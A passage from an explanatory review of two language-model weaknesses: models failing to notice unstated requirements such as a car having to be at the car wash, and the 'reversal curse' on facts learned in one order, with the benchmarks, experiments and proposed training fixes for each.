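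By July 2026, the best models nearly always accounted for requirements like this one when choosing between two answers, but some others still missed them about half the time. Many models also made the opposite mistake, assuming a requirement that didn't apply.

### The first large test

Four days after the original post, Wunderlich put the question to 53 models from all the main developers (*Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, 2026). Each had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give a reason. On a single try, 11 correctly chose "drive". Wunderlich then asked each model ten more times, and only five were right every time: Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite and Grok-4. Another 33 were wrong every time.

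The models were about as accurate in the repeated test as in the first, although Wunderlich describes the repeated test as going worse. They gave 106 right answers in 530 tries (20%), compared with 11 in 53 (21%) the first time. Fewer models passed the repeated test because its standard was stricter.

Most wrong answers cited the short distance of 50 metres and the fuel saved by walking. Some came close to the right answer, such as Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion to walk to the car wash and then drive the car through it. The reasoning in some right answers was no better. Perplexity's Sonar chose driving because walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them causes pollution. In the repeated test, it gave the same argument ten times but chose walking each time.

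### What 10,000 people said

Wunderlich also had the survey company Rapidata put the same two options to 10,000 people, and only 71.5% said drive. Seven of the 53 models did better than that over ten tries, and the other 46 did worse.

This makes it harder to call the failure inhuman, because 28.5% of people also get the car wash question wrong. Tang's *BrainBench* includes a similar question about returning a rental car. Tang wrote that every human immediately sees the answer, which isn't true of the car wash question, and had no formal human baseline to support the claim.

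Some participants were probably careless, but random clicking is unlikely to explain all the errors. Half of random clicks would be right, so 57% of participants would have had to click at random to produce 28.5% wrong answers. The question may also have misled people. Someone who knows that the car has to be at the car wash has no reason to ask whether to walk, so a listener may assume that the trip has some other purpose.

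People do much better when they are trained, paid and answering carefully. In *The Model Says Walk* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), annotators chose the right option 96.5% of the time on questions with a similar unstated requirement. That figure is somewhat too high, because the researchers kept only questions on which the annotators largely agreed. The failure therefore looks inhuman compared with careful people, but much less so compared with people answering quickly on a phone or website. Even those people did far better than the 33 models that were never right.

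### Moving the car wash farther away

A correct answer to the car wash question is weak evidence that a model has taken the car into account, because a model that always recommends driving will also get it right. Li and colleagues therefore compared trips that require the car with trips that don't, such as going to the car wash to buy a gift card.

Their first experiment varied the distance. For seven openly available models, they computed the score

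*s* = log *p*(walk) − log *p*(drive),

where *p*(walk) and *p*(drive) are the probabilities that the model assigns to each word as its immediate answer. A score of zero means that the two are equally likely, and a score of +2 means that walking is about 7.4 times as likely as driving. The models wrote no reasoning first. The researchers calculated the score at 14 distances from 10 metres to 100 kilometres, both for a car wash and for a coffee shop, to which people can walk if it is close enough.

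In six of the seven models, the car wash score started well above zero and fell as the distance grew, much as the coffee shop score did. Having to bring the car lowered the score by roughly the same amount at every distance. If the need for the car had determined the answer, the score would have been below zero at every distance.

| Model | Coffee shop at 10 m | Car wash at 10 m | Average difference over all distances | Shortest distance at which the model favours driving to the car wash |
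|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +26.7 | +12.8 | −10.1 | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | +13.8 | +5.0 | −4.9 | 200 m |
| Qwen3-14B | +17.8 | +11.8 | −7.1 | 500 m |
| Qwen3-32B | +8.4 | +4.9 | −2.9 | 2 km |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +6.1 | +2.4 | −2.4 | 1 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +4.6 | +2.7 | −2.0 | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.9 | −2.1 | −2.5 | 10 m |

Qwen3-32B, for example, favoured walking to a car wash a kilometre away. The goal of washing the car had some effect, since the model still favoured walking at longer distances when the goal was to get coffee, but the effect was too small to make it favour driving.

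The amount is only roughly constant. For Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two trips was 8.8 at 10 metres but averaged 4.9 over all distances. Performance also did not improve steadily with model size. With the car wash 100 metres away, the average scores of the Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion weights were +13.8, +4.7, +12.0 and +5.9.

GPT-OSS-120B was the only model to favour driving at every distance, and it did so for all six wordings of the question at 100 metres. A test of accuracy would have counted this as a success, but the model had little preference for walking in the first place. Its score was only +0.9 even for coffee 10 metres away. The average difference for any of the seven models would have pushed that score below zero, while GPT-OSS-120B's own difference of −2.5 would not have pushed any of the other six models' scores below zero at 10 metres.

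Li and colleagues also point out that GPT-OSS-120B's car wash score still fell with distance. This is weaker evidence, because a long distance is a second good reason to drive, and a model that fully understood the requirement might also become more confident. Results on other questions are stronger evidence. GPT-OSS-120B was right only 31.7% of the time on a broader set of questions in which something has to be brought along, and once in ten tries in Wunderlich's test. The model could write more than one word in both of those tests, so the results aren't directly comparable with the scores, but they suggest that a model with only a weak preference for walking hasn't necessarily noticed that the car has to be brought along.

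### Scoring questions in pairs

Most commercial models don't provide the probabilities needed for this experiment, so Li and colleagues wrote CORE-100 to test them. It has 100 scenarios, each with two versions that offer a demanding option and an easier one. In the first version, an unstated requirement makes the demanding option correct. In the second, a small edit removes that requirement. In one scenario, the edit replaces a couch, which is too heavy to carry, with a lamp.

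Five annotators judged each version, and at least four had to agree on the answer. The researchers' own car wash scenario appears to be among 15 that failed these checks even after a rewrite, though it may have failed only because one version sounded unnatural.

They measured how well a model tells the two versions apart by its *selectivity*:

*S* = *p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>R</sub>

Here *p*<sub>A</sub> is how often the model chooses the demanding option when the requirement applies, and *p*<sub>R</sub> is how often it does so when the requirement has been removed. GPT-5.4 chose the demanding option 91.6% of the time in the first case and 30.6% in the second, so its selectivity was 0.916 − 0.306 = 0.610. A perfect model would score 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always recommended driving would score 1 − 1 = 0, even though it would answer the ordinary car wash question correctly every time.

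The last column of this table covers only the 16 scenarios in which something must be at the destination, such as the car at a car wash.

| | Requirement applies | Requirement removed | Selectivity | Something has to be present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 99.3% | 11.7% | 0.876 | 96% |
| Human annotators | 96.5% | 9.8% | 0.867 | not reported |
| DeepSeek R1 | 96.4% | 12.1% | 0.843 | 85% |
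| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.3% | 16.7% | 0.826 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 18.4% | 0.816 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94.0% | 22.6% | 0.714 | 69% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.4% | 23.7% | 0.637 | 48% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91.6% | 30.6% | 0.610 | 47% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 80.4% | 39.4% | 0.410 | 28% |

All ten models that Li and colleagues tested, including two not shown here, chose the demanding option when it wasn't needed more often than they missed it when it was. Accuracy on the version where the requirement applied, taken alone, made every model look better than it was and changed the ranking. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on that version but came fourth in selectivity.

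Li and colleagues report that nine of the ten models were less selective than people. But for DeepSeek R1, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the human score lies within the 95% interval, and that score overstates how selective people are because the same ratings were used to decide which scenarios to keep. The best four models were probably about as selective as careful people, and GPT-5.4 was clearly less selective.

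Selectivity also weights the two errors equally, though one is often worse than the other. Driving to buy a gift card wastes a little fuel, but someone who walks to have their car washed has to go back for the car. A user might reasonably prefer Claude Opus 4.6, which never missed a requirement, to a model with slightly higher selectivity that sometimes missed one.

### Why presence is the hardest requirement

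Questions that require bringing something along were the hardest in both of the researchers' tests. Their other test, the Heuristic Override Benchmark, has 500 prompts covering five kinds of requirement. One is presence, meaning that something has to be brought along. The other four are that the chosen means can do the job, that nothing rules the plan out (such as a flat tyre when the plan is to drive), that the place offers the service, and that any necessary steps or opening hours allow it. Fourteen models averaged 61.5% on presence and 81.7% to 93.3% on the other four.

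In CORE-100, models were right 73% of the time when the unstated requirement was that something had to be present, and at least 92% of the time for every other kind of requirement. One question asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on a car. On average, the models correctly said to drive 46% of the time.

The short distance probably explains part of this failure. Li and colleagues wrote 19 scenarios in three versions, weakening the misleading detail each time, for example by moving the car wash from 50 metres away to two miles away. Average accuracy rose from 70.0% to 76.1% and then 84.3%.

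They conclude that frontier models have not solved the car wash problem. This is true of GPT-5.4, whose misses in CORE-100 all involved presence, but Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no presence errors in that benchmark. Both did worse on the other benchmark's presence questions, scoring 80.6% and 91.1% respectively. Models answered those questions in their own words, which may be harder than choosing between two labelled options. Another language model graded the answers, and two human annotators agreed with it about 90% of the time, so some of the apparent errors may be grading mistakes.

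### Knowing the requirement and using it

Models usually have the knowledge that a car has to be at the car wash to be washed, but they don't always apply such requirements when the prompt leaves them out. When Li and colleagues added a clause stating the requirement, such as that the couch is too heavy to carry, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 80.4% to 96.7% and GPT-OSS-120B's from 87.4% to 98.4%. An irrelevant clause of similar length, about the colour of the couch, made almost no difference.

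*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with impossible requests, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon. Its 1,145 requests surround the impossible part with numbers that could be used in a calculation. Claude Opus 4.7 avoided the trap in 54.8% of cases and GPT-5.5 in 45.5%. GLM-5.1 complied with 28.6% of the requests without detecting any problem, and in a further 44.0% it detected the problem but complied anyway.

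These scores are weak evidence of how often models fail in everyday use, because Wu and colleagues rewrote the requests until they misled a strong reasoning model and kept the ones that did. They also included no matching requests that could be carried out, so a model that refused everything would have scored well.

They then returned to cases in which four of the models had recognised the problem but complied anyway. When asked about the relevant fact on its own, each model was right more than 90% of the time. This is not very surprising, since the models had already mentioned the problem in their first answers, but it suggests that they complied for some reason other than ignorance.

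### Prompts that seemed to help

Jo tried several ways of getting Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer the car wash question correctly. With no special instructions, it was wrong in all 20 attempts. It got 6 of 20 right when told about the user, including that their car was parked in the driveway, and 17 of 20 when asked to describe the situation, task, action and result, in that order. In all 17, the model had described the task as getting the car to the car wash, while in the other three it had focused on getting the person there.

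The same instructions worked less well inside a longer prompt. Jo (2026), *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered correctly in all 100 attempts when the instructions were in a shorter prompt. Jo also tested the 60-line prompt of an interview-coaching product, which contained the same four steps but also told the model to lead with specifics. With that prompt, the model was right in none of 20 attempts for one user profile and 6 of 20 for another. In one response, it first recommended walking and then wrote an analysis that correctly identified the need for the car. Jo concludes that the steps help only if they come before the answer. This is plausible, but the two prompts differed in many other ways.

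Jo asked only the version in which driving is right, so the scores can't show whether the prompts would also make a model drive to buy a gift card. Li and colleagues tested this with three prompts on four models, using both versions of each scenario. The prompts told the model to think step by step, to list the conditions necessary for the goal, or to break the goal into parts. Only one of the 12 combinations clearly improved selectivity. Telling DeepSeek R1 to break the goal into parts raised its score by 0.041.

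The gains mostly disappeared because a prompt can make a model choose the demanding option more often whether or not it is necessary. Asking DeepSeek R1 to list the necessary conditions raised its rate of demanding choices by 2.6 percentage points when the requirement applied and by 3.6 points when it didn't. Its selectivity fell by 0.010, even though its accuracy on the first version improved. A fourth prompt, to imagine that the most prominent resource or place was missing, made DeepSeek R1 choose the demanding option unnecessarily 31 points more often.

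That explanation doesn't cover every case. On the Heuristic Override Benchmark, listing the conditions raised the share of prompts that GPT-5.4 got right in all ten attempts from 65.8% to 74.8%. The share rose both when the requirement applied (71.8% to 82.4%) and when it didn't (58.9% to 70.9%), so GPT-5.4 was not simply becoming more cautious. On CORE-100, the same prompt hardly changed GPT-5.4's accuracy when the requirement applied and made it more likely to choose the demanding option unnecessarily. Li and colleagues say they can't attribute the disagreement to one cause because the two benchmarks differ in their questions, format and scoring.

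### More reasoning or a newer model

In IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge*, company scientist Chris Hay says the models that fail are usually small or have thinking turned off. The evidence only partly supports this.

Horrocks (2026), in *The Carwash Test, Part II*, asked a similar question in ordinary chat apps with thinking on and off. GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.5 answered incorrectly with thinking off and correctly with it on, while GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 were wrong both times. Each result comes from a single attempt. With thinking off, the four GPT models gave the same wrong answer word for word, so they may have been using one underlying model, and their answers shouldn't count as four separate failures.

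Thinking could also make a model abandon the right answer. In April, DeepSeek R1 worked out that the car had to be at the car wash, then decided that the question was a riddle and recommended walking, much as models do with altered riddles. An updated version answered correctly in May.

Switching to a newer model sometimes helped when more reasoning didn't. *GPT vs Opus frontier model reasoning benchmark report* (2026) describes a homemade test of 94 short questions. At its highest reasoning effort, GPT-5.4 missed only the car wash question. GPT-5.5 answered it correctly at medium effort, and Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 did so at their highest. These results also come from single attempts.

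*BrainBench* gives a larger comparison, though only five of its questions resemble the car wash question, and GPT-4o got none of those right. With thinking off for both models, GPT-5.4 scored 31 percentage points higher overall than GPT-4o. Turning thinking on added only about three points. The 31-point gain reflects everything OpenAI changed between the two models, possibly including reasoning training, so it doesn't show that scale was responsible.

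Reasoning training itself may not help much with everyday judgements. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) tested models on inferences where formal logic and everyday judgement can disagree. Ordinary models told to reason step by step often did better than reasoning models built from the same base model. This is only a hint about the car wash question, because the tasks are quite different.

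Newer models may also have learned the answer from the internet, as they may have done with "strawberry". Marina Danilevsky, another IBM scientist, says that the question no longer works because models have learned it. But in *I Want to Wash My Car*, a later poll of 35 models by Wunderlich's company, Opper, 22 still said walk and 12 said drive. Learning from the internet also can't explain why five models were right every time in February, since the discussion was then only four days old and could hardly have been in their training data.

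There appear to be no published car wash results for the leading models of autumn 2026. In July, the best models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, noticed every time that something had to be present when they were given two options. The failure was less common in GPT-5.4 than in GPT-4o. GPT-5.4 did far better on trick questions overall but still told people to leave the car behind about half the time.

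## The reversal curse: learning that A is B but not that B is A

In 2023, GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but could not name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that models which learn a fact in one order generally can't recall it in the other.

The failure affects only facts stored in the weights, and making models larger did not reduce it. Reasoning training helps a little, because a model can guess names and check them one at a time. Changes to the training text or the training task help much more.

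### Invented celebrities and real ones

To test models on facts they could not have seen, Berglund and colleagues had GPT-4 invent celebrities, such as Uriah Hawthorne, the composer of "Abyssal Melodies". They then fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on sentences about these people, with each fact worded 30 ways. The name always came before the description for 30 celebrities and after it for another 30. A third group of 30 appeared in both orders, in separate texts, so that the model could learn that such facts are reversible.

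These are the results for the largest GPT-3 model:

| Order in training | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% is low partly because the model had to reproduce a whole description exactly, which is harder than reproducing a name.

A model could score 0% and still have learned something if the right name had become more likely, but not likely enough to come first. Berglund and colleagues therefore compared the probability of the right name with that of a random one in GPT-3 models with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion weights, training each model three times. In 11 of the 12 runs, the right name was on average slightly less probable than the random one, and no difference was statistically significant. The result did not change with model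 size or with a larger set of 40,000 training texts, which they tried on the smallest model.

Fine-tuning on a few dozen facts is very different from a model's original training, but Berglund and colleagues cite two other studies from 2023 that also found evidence of the reversal curse. In one, models trained from scratch on synthetic text failed completely at reversal. The other estimated how much each training text influences a model's output, and found that texts stating a fact in the matching order had far more influence than texts stating it in reverse.

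The test on real people started from 1,000 popular celebrities. GPT-4 named their parents correctly 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 pairs of parent and child. Given the parent, it named the child in only 33% of these pairs, even though one right answer in ten tries was enough. Because the pairs included only cases where GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly, it failed to reverse two-thirds of the facts it could recall in the other direction.

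This result is weaker evidence of the reversal curse than the result for invented celebrities, because nobody outside OpenAI knows whether GPT-4's training data stated each fact in one order or both. The questions also differ in difficulty, since a celebrity's parent may share a name with many other people. GPT-4 may also have declined to answer some questions because OpenAI trained it not to reveal information about private individuals. That can't be the whole explanation, because Meta's Llama-1 models had no such training and were also much better at naming the parent than the child.

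Like the "strawberry" question, the Tom Cruise question is now too famous to be a good test. The 2023 paper itself contains the sentence "Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise".

### The same facts in the prompt

Models reverse a fact easily when it is in the prompt. Berglund and colleagues put the sentence about each invented celebrity in GPT-3's prompt and asked a question that required reversing it. Even the smallest model scored 100% in one direction and 96.7% in the other, and the larger models scored 100% in both. The reversal curse therefore doesn't mean that models can't infer "B is A" from "A is B".

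Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) made the comparison more directly in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*. They gave Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash the whole set of celebrity sentences, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning, and tested whether it could pick the right name from four. The model was almost always right with the sentences in the prompt and almost always wrong after fine-tuning.

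Random guessing would have scored 25%, so the fine-tuned model did worse than chance. Lampinen and colleagues found that it always preferred names that had been answers during training, whatever the description. A score near zero on this test reflects this preference as well as missing knowledge. The probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured are better evidence that the knowledge is missing.

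The gap between reversing facts given in context and reversing facts learned through fine-tuning is sometimes narrower. Having the facts in context helped less when they were nonsense statements such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". And fine-tuning alone gave some success at reversal when the facts belonged to a larger body of knowledge. For example, a model that has learned "birds include eagles" may get "eagles are a type of bird" right because other training texts mention that eagles have wings, which lets it infer the answer without reversing the original statement.

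If a company fine-tunes a chatbot on its internal documents, the model may be able to identify a part from its number but not give the number when asked about the part. It can answer both questions if the relevant document is in the prompt.

### Why training on "A then B" teaches nothing about B

The cause is easiest to see in a very small language model, one that looks only at the previous token. Such a model is just a table of scores. Let *W*[x, y] be the score for token y straight after token x. The probability of y after x is

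*p*(y | x) = *e*<sup>*W*[x, y]</sup> / Σ<sub>v</sub> *e*<sup>*W*[x, v]</sup>,

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary.

Training on "A then B" reduces the penalty −log *p*(B | A). This penalty depends only on the scores in row A, so a training step with learning rate η has these effects:

- *W*[A, B] rises by η × (1 − *p*(B | A))
- *W*[A, v] falls by η × *p*(v | A), for every other token v
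- *W*[B, v] stays the same for every v

Suppose there are four tokens, all scores start at zero, and η is 1. Each token then has a 25% probability of following any other. One step raises *W*[A, B] to 0.75 and lowers the rest of row A to −0.25, so the probability of B after A rises to about 48%. After thousands of steps it is close to 100%. The probability of A after B stays at 25% throughout, and only text in which A follows B could raise it.

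In a real model each token has an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it, and the model computes scores from these lists. Training on one pair of tokens could therefore affect others. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the effect is small if the embeddings are long and random. If *L* is the average penalty on the training text and *L*<sub>rev</sub> is the penalty on the unseen reverse fact, then with high probability

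*L*<sub>rev</sub>(now) / *L*<sub>rev</sub>(start) ≥ (*L*(now) / *L*(start))<sup>ε</sup>,

where ε can be as small as one likes if the embeddings are long enough. With ε = 0.01, cutting the training penalty to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse penalty at no less than 93% of its own.

They proved a similar result for a single-layer version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. Each training sentence has three tokens: an entity, an arrow for the relation, and another entity. Many pairs appear in both directions, with one arrow for "is the parent of" and another for "is the child of". The probability the model gives to a sentence it has seen approaches 1, but when it has seen a pair in only one direction, the probability it gives to the reverse never exceeds 1/*M*, where *M* is the vocabulary size.

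This result is weaker than it sounds, because the simplified transformer's prediction depends only on the first entity and ignores the arrow. The model therefore cannot learn that the arrows are opposites, however many examples it is trained on, and it behaves just like the table of scores. The proof also assumes that each entity is one token and that the relevant scores start at zero.

Zhu and colleagues found the same result in an experiment without most of these simplifications. They trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both directions and 60 in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than chance on the 60 missing reversals.

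More examples can change this. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary transformers on facts about at least 2,500 entities in both directions, again with a single token for each entity, for up to three million steps. On unseen reversals, the transformers reached a *mean reciprocal rank* between 0.81 and 0.98. This measure averages 1 divided by the position of the right answer in the model's ranking, so always ranking it first scores 1 and always ranking it second scores 0.5. The reported scores are somewhat inflated because they are the best on the test facts at any point in training, but they still show that left-to-right training doesn't make reversal impossible.

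The success disappeared when Wang and Sun gave each entity a first name and a last name, each a separate token shared with nine other entities. The transformers then got 0.0% of reversals right at every depth tested. Wang and Sun suggest two causes. The first is that a transformer represents an entity in its early layers when it reads the name and in its late layers when it is about to write it, and nothing in training ensures that the two representations match. The second is that entities with similar names activate many of the same weights, so learning a fact about one person interferes with what the model has stored about another.

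To test this, they built a model that predicts the internal representation of the next entity instead of its tokens. It learned to reverse many facts, but did worse when the network was deeper or more entities shared a name. It also needed the location of each entity's representation in the network in advance, which ordinary text does not provide.

### Two-step recall, which reasoning repairs

A chain of thought can combine two facts that a model learned separately. Suppose a model has learned from one text that Alice works for Acme and from another that Acme is based in Leeds. It may fail to name the city where Alice's employer is based if it has to answer at once. In the table of scores, training raised the score for Acme after Alice and the score for Leeds after Acme, but never the score for Leeds after Alice. If the model first writes "Acme", that word is in its context, and the model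 can use the second fact to produce "Leeds". Zhu and colleagues proved that their one-layer transformer needs this written step, unless both facts appeared together in one training text.

A model has no intermediate step it can write to help it recall a reversed fact. If it has only seen "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer", it has learned what follows "Tom Cruise". When a question contains only the mother's name, the model must produce "Tom Cruise" before it can use the fact, and "Tom Cruise" is already the answer to the question.

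Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, tested both kinds of recall in Gemini 2.5 Flash, already a reasoning model. They fine-tuned it on invented facts, showed it examples of useful reasoning written by another model, and then gave it further reasoning training on questions about those facts. Some questions required combining two facts, much like working out that dogs are warm-blooded because dogs are mammals and mammals are warm-blooded. The model answered these almost as well as it did with all the facts in the prompt.

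This skill carried over to a second set of invented facts, on which the model had no reasoning training. The improvement also extended to reversals that the model could work out another way, like the one about eagles. On strict reversals, where there was no other way, the model still did much worse than it did with the facts in context.

### Guessing a name and checking it

A reasoning model can still answer some strict reversals by guessing. It proposes a name, recalls what it knows about that person, and tries another if the description doesn't match. Each check uses the fact in the order the model learned it.

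Chaudhry and colleagues trained Gemini to do this with 120 invented celebrities. In one successful attempt, the model was asked who had swum with the Kraken. It recalled that Cassidy Hammond was an architect, that Tessa Montgomery raced hoverboards and that Tyler Oakridge had walked on Mars, and rejected each one. It went through more than a dozen other people, at one point returning to a novelist it had already ruled out.

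The reasoning model got some reversals right and improved with more attempts, but its accuracy on a single attempt was low. Fine-tuning without reasoning produced no correct reversals even with 16 attempts per question.

Guessing works only if the model can produce the right name. Chaudhry and colleagues made this easier by also training the model to output random names from the list. A longer list also gives the model more chances to accept a wrong name. With 120 names in random order and no repeats, the right one comes up after about 60 guesses on average. If the model wrongly accepts 1% of the wrong names, it has only a 55% chance of rejecting 60 in a row (0.99<sup>60</sup> ≈ 0.55). Chaudhry and colleagues found that models often made mistakes when checking facts this way.

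The method should therefore suit questions with a short list of possible answers. A model asked which US president's mother was called Nancy Hanks has fewer than 50 people to check, but to name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son it would have to go through thousands of famous people and might not reach Tom Cruise.

The researchers taught Gemini this strategy, so the result is little evidence of how often ordinary reasoning models use it. There is little other evidence. *RECALL* (2025) cites earlier work in which the curse persisted in models that could write a chain of thought. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), Jeon, Shin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a recent model they describe as reasoning-oriented. It got at most 3% of reversed questions right, but they limited its answers to 32 tokens, which is barely enough to check one or two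 names.

On this evidence, the reversal curse persists for facts a model has seen in only one order. Scale had no effect on it, and even after reasoning training aimed at the problem, most single attempts were wrong. Users will notice it less than these tests suggest, because text about well-known people and events usually gives the facts in both orders. An article that introduces Valentina Tereshkova as the first woman in space may later say that "the first woman in space, Valentina Tereshkova," went into politics. *RECALL* studies how such repetition in ordinary text reduces the problem. Larger training sets contain more of this repetition, so a newer model may answer more reversed questions without being any better at reversing facts it has seen in only one order.

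### Putting both orders in the training text

The table of scores suggests that training on text in which A comes after B could fix the problem. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) did this by using every text twice, once forwards and once backwards. They kept names and some other phrases intact, so "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" would become something like "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is mother's Tom Cruise". Models trained this way did far better on reversal tasks than ordinary models trained with the same amount of computation. Golovneva and colleagues argue that collecting more text won't solve the problem, because most facts are rare and even the whole internet may state them in only one order.

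Training only on backwards text shifts the problem to the other direction. *LEDOM* (2025), a language model that reads and writes from right to left, could complete relations that ordinary models fail to complete, such as supplying the name that comes before "is the author of Harry Potter". By the same reasoning as before, it should have trouble with facts in the usual direction, and a model needs to handle both directions.

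Lampinen and colleagues improved a model's training text by using its ability to reverse facts given in the prompt. They prompted a model to write rephrasings, reversals and other inferences from the training sentences, then added these to the fine-tuning data. Accuracy on reversed celebrity questions rose from near zero to about the level reached with the facts in the prompt. But every fact needs this treatment. When Chaudhry and colleagues applied a similar method to one set of facts but not to a second, the model did no better on the second set than with ordinary fine-tuning.

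### Training the model to fill in blanks

Another fix keeps the sentences in their usual order but changes the training task. The model has to fill in a hidden word using the words on both sides, so "A is B" sometimes becomes "blank is B". This trains the model to predict A from B, which next-token prediction on the same sentence never does.

*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks. After both had learned the same facts, GLM correctly answered about 80% of one kind of reversed question, while Llama answered 0%. A fine-tuning method that let Llama use text on both sides of a gap raised its accuracy by about 70 percentage points.

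Coda-Forno and colleagues tried two versions of this repair. The first was the standard fill-in-the-blank task, using BERT, an older type of model that reads in both directions at once. The second works with ordinary left-to-right models. The model reads a copy of the sentence with some words blanked out, then writes the full sentence, so it has already seen B in the first copy when it writes A.

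The training data gave some facts in both orders and others in only one, and the test covered the reverse of those given in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0%. The last column of this table gives the results when the researchers blanked out other words but never A, the answer to the reversed question.

| Facts | Fill-in-the-blank | Blanked copy, then full sentence | A never blanked out |
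|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial symbols | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Invented celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

The first two columns don't show which method is better, because their results on nonsense words and celebrities come from different models, BERT with 340 million weights and Google's Gemma 3 with 4 billion. The zeros show that seeing text on both sides of a gap was not enough. The models learned to reverse facts only if training sometimes required them to produce A.

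### Models that don't write from left to right

Diffusion language models also learn by filling in blanks, but the share of words hidden in a text is random and sometimes nearly all of them. They write answers the same way, starting from a row of blanks and filling them in over several steps, in any order.

Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, and three ordinary ones on facts in a single direction. These are the scores on the reversed questions:

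| Facts in training | LLaDA 8B | Dream 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parent, then child | 48.3% | 50.0% | 15.9% | 0.5% | 3.0% |
| Child, then parent | 43.7% | 54.0% | 6.9% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| General facts (T-REx) | 81.5% | 35.0% | 2.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% |

The diffusion models did much better, though they still reversed only about half of the family relations. Dream did worse on general facts, possibly because its developers started from an ordinary left-to-right model.

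Training a model to fill in blanks helps with the reversal curse, but the reason is less obvious than it seems. Training on "blank is B" teaches the model to produce A when B is on the right. The reversed question, "B is blank", puts B on the left, which the model never practised. Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer by separating two things that a transformer does. It stores how strongly B supports A as an answer, and it uses attention to find B in the text. In many modern transformers, position affects only the attention, so the model can use what it has stored about B on either side of the blank, as long as attention still finds B.

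They tested this on one-layer models by changing how the model represents position. On ten-token sequences, a method that mixes position into the stored information gave 11.5% accuracy on reversals. RoPE, which is common in current models and affects only attention, gave 43.1%. ALiBi, which also affects only attention but alters it less, gave 99.8%. All three models learned the forward direction almost perfectly, so the differences are good evidence for the explanation, at least in very small models. A one-layer model that predicted the next token scored 0% on reversals.

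### The identity bridge

Most repairs either show the model reversed text or change the training task. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, kept next-token prediction and added sentences that seem to contain no information. To teach a model that Alice's husband is Bob, they trained it on three questions and answers:

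- The name of Alice's husband is? Bob.
- The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice.
- The name of Bob is? Bob.

The test question, "The wife of Bob is?", never appeared in training. With 100 random couples, the accuracy of a Llama model with 1 billion parameters rose from about 0% to about 50%.

A simplified version of their argument uses the table of scores again. The fact about the husband raises the score for Bob after Alice. The other two sentences raise the scores for Alice after Alice and for Bob after Bob. That fills three of the four cells:

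| | Next: Alice | Next: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| After Alice | 1 | 1 |
| After Bob | *x* | 1 |

If each cell were a separate number, *x* would stay at zero. But a transformer computes such a table by multiplying smaller tables of weights, and training then tends to find a solution with a small *nuclear norm*, a measure of how complicated a table is. For a table with two rows and two columns, the square of the nuclear norm is the sum of the squared cells plus twice the absolute value of the determinant. Here that is

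3 + *x*² + 2|1 − *x*|,

which equals 5 when *x* is 0 and reaches its minimum of 4 when *x* is 1. The simplest table that fits the three known cells therefore also contains the reverse fact. Without the two extra sentences, the cells on the diagonal could be zero as well, and the simplest table would have *x* = 0.

The method is delicate. It failed when the plainer sentence "The name of Alice is Alice" replaced the one about the wife of Alice's husband. Accuracy was close to 100% when each name was a single token, about 50% with two tokens and 10% with three, which fits Wang and Sun's finding that names are a large part of the difficulty. Accuracy also depended on *weight decay*, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. It ranged from 12% to 55% across the values tried, and the main experiments used the best one, so the 50% is probably optimistic.

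The model also learned to copy the name in the question, which gives the right answer in examples like "The wife of Alice's husband is? Alice". Early in training, it almost always answered "Bob" when asked for the wife of Bob. This error faded within about 200 steps but never disappeared.

As Ma and colleagues emphasise, they never trained the model on a reversed fact, but the sentence about the wife of Alice's husband does train it to produce "Alice" in answer to a description of Bob. The method is therefore consistent with the finding by Coda-Forno and colleagues that a model learns to recall A from B only if training makes it produce A.

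### One fact or two

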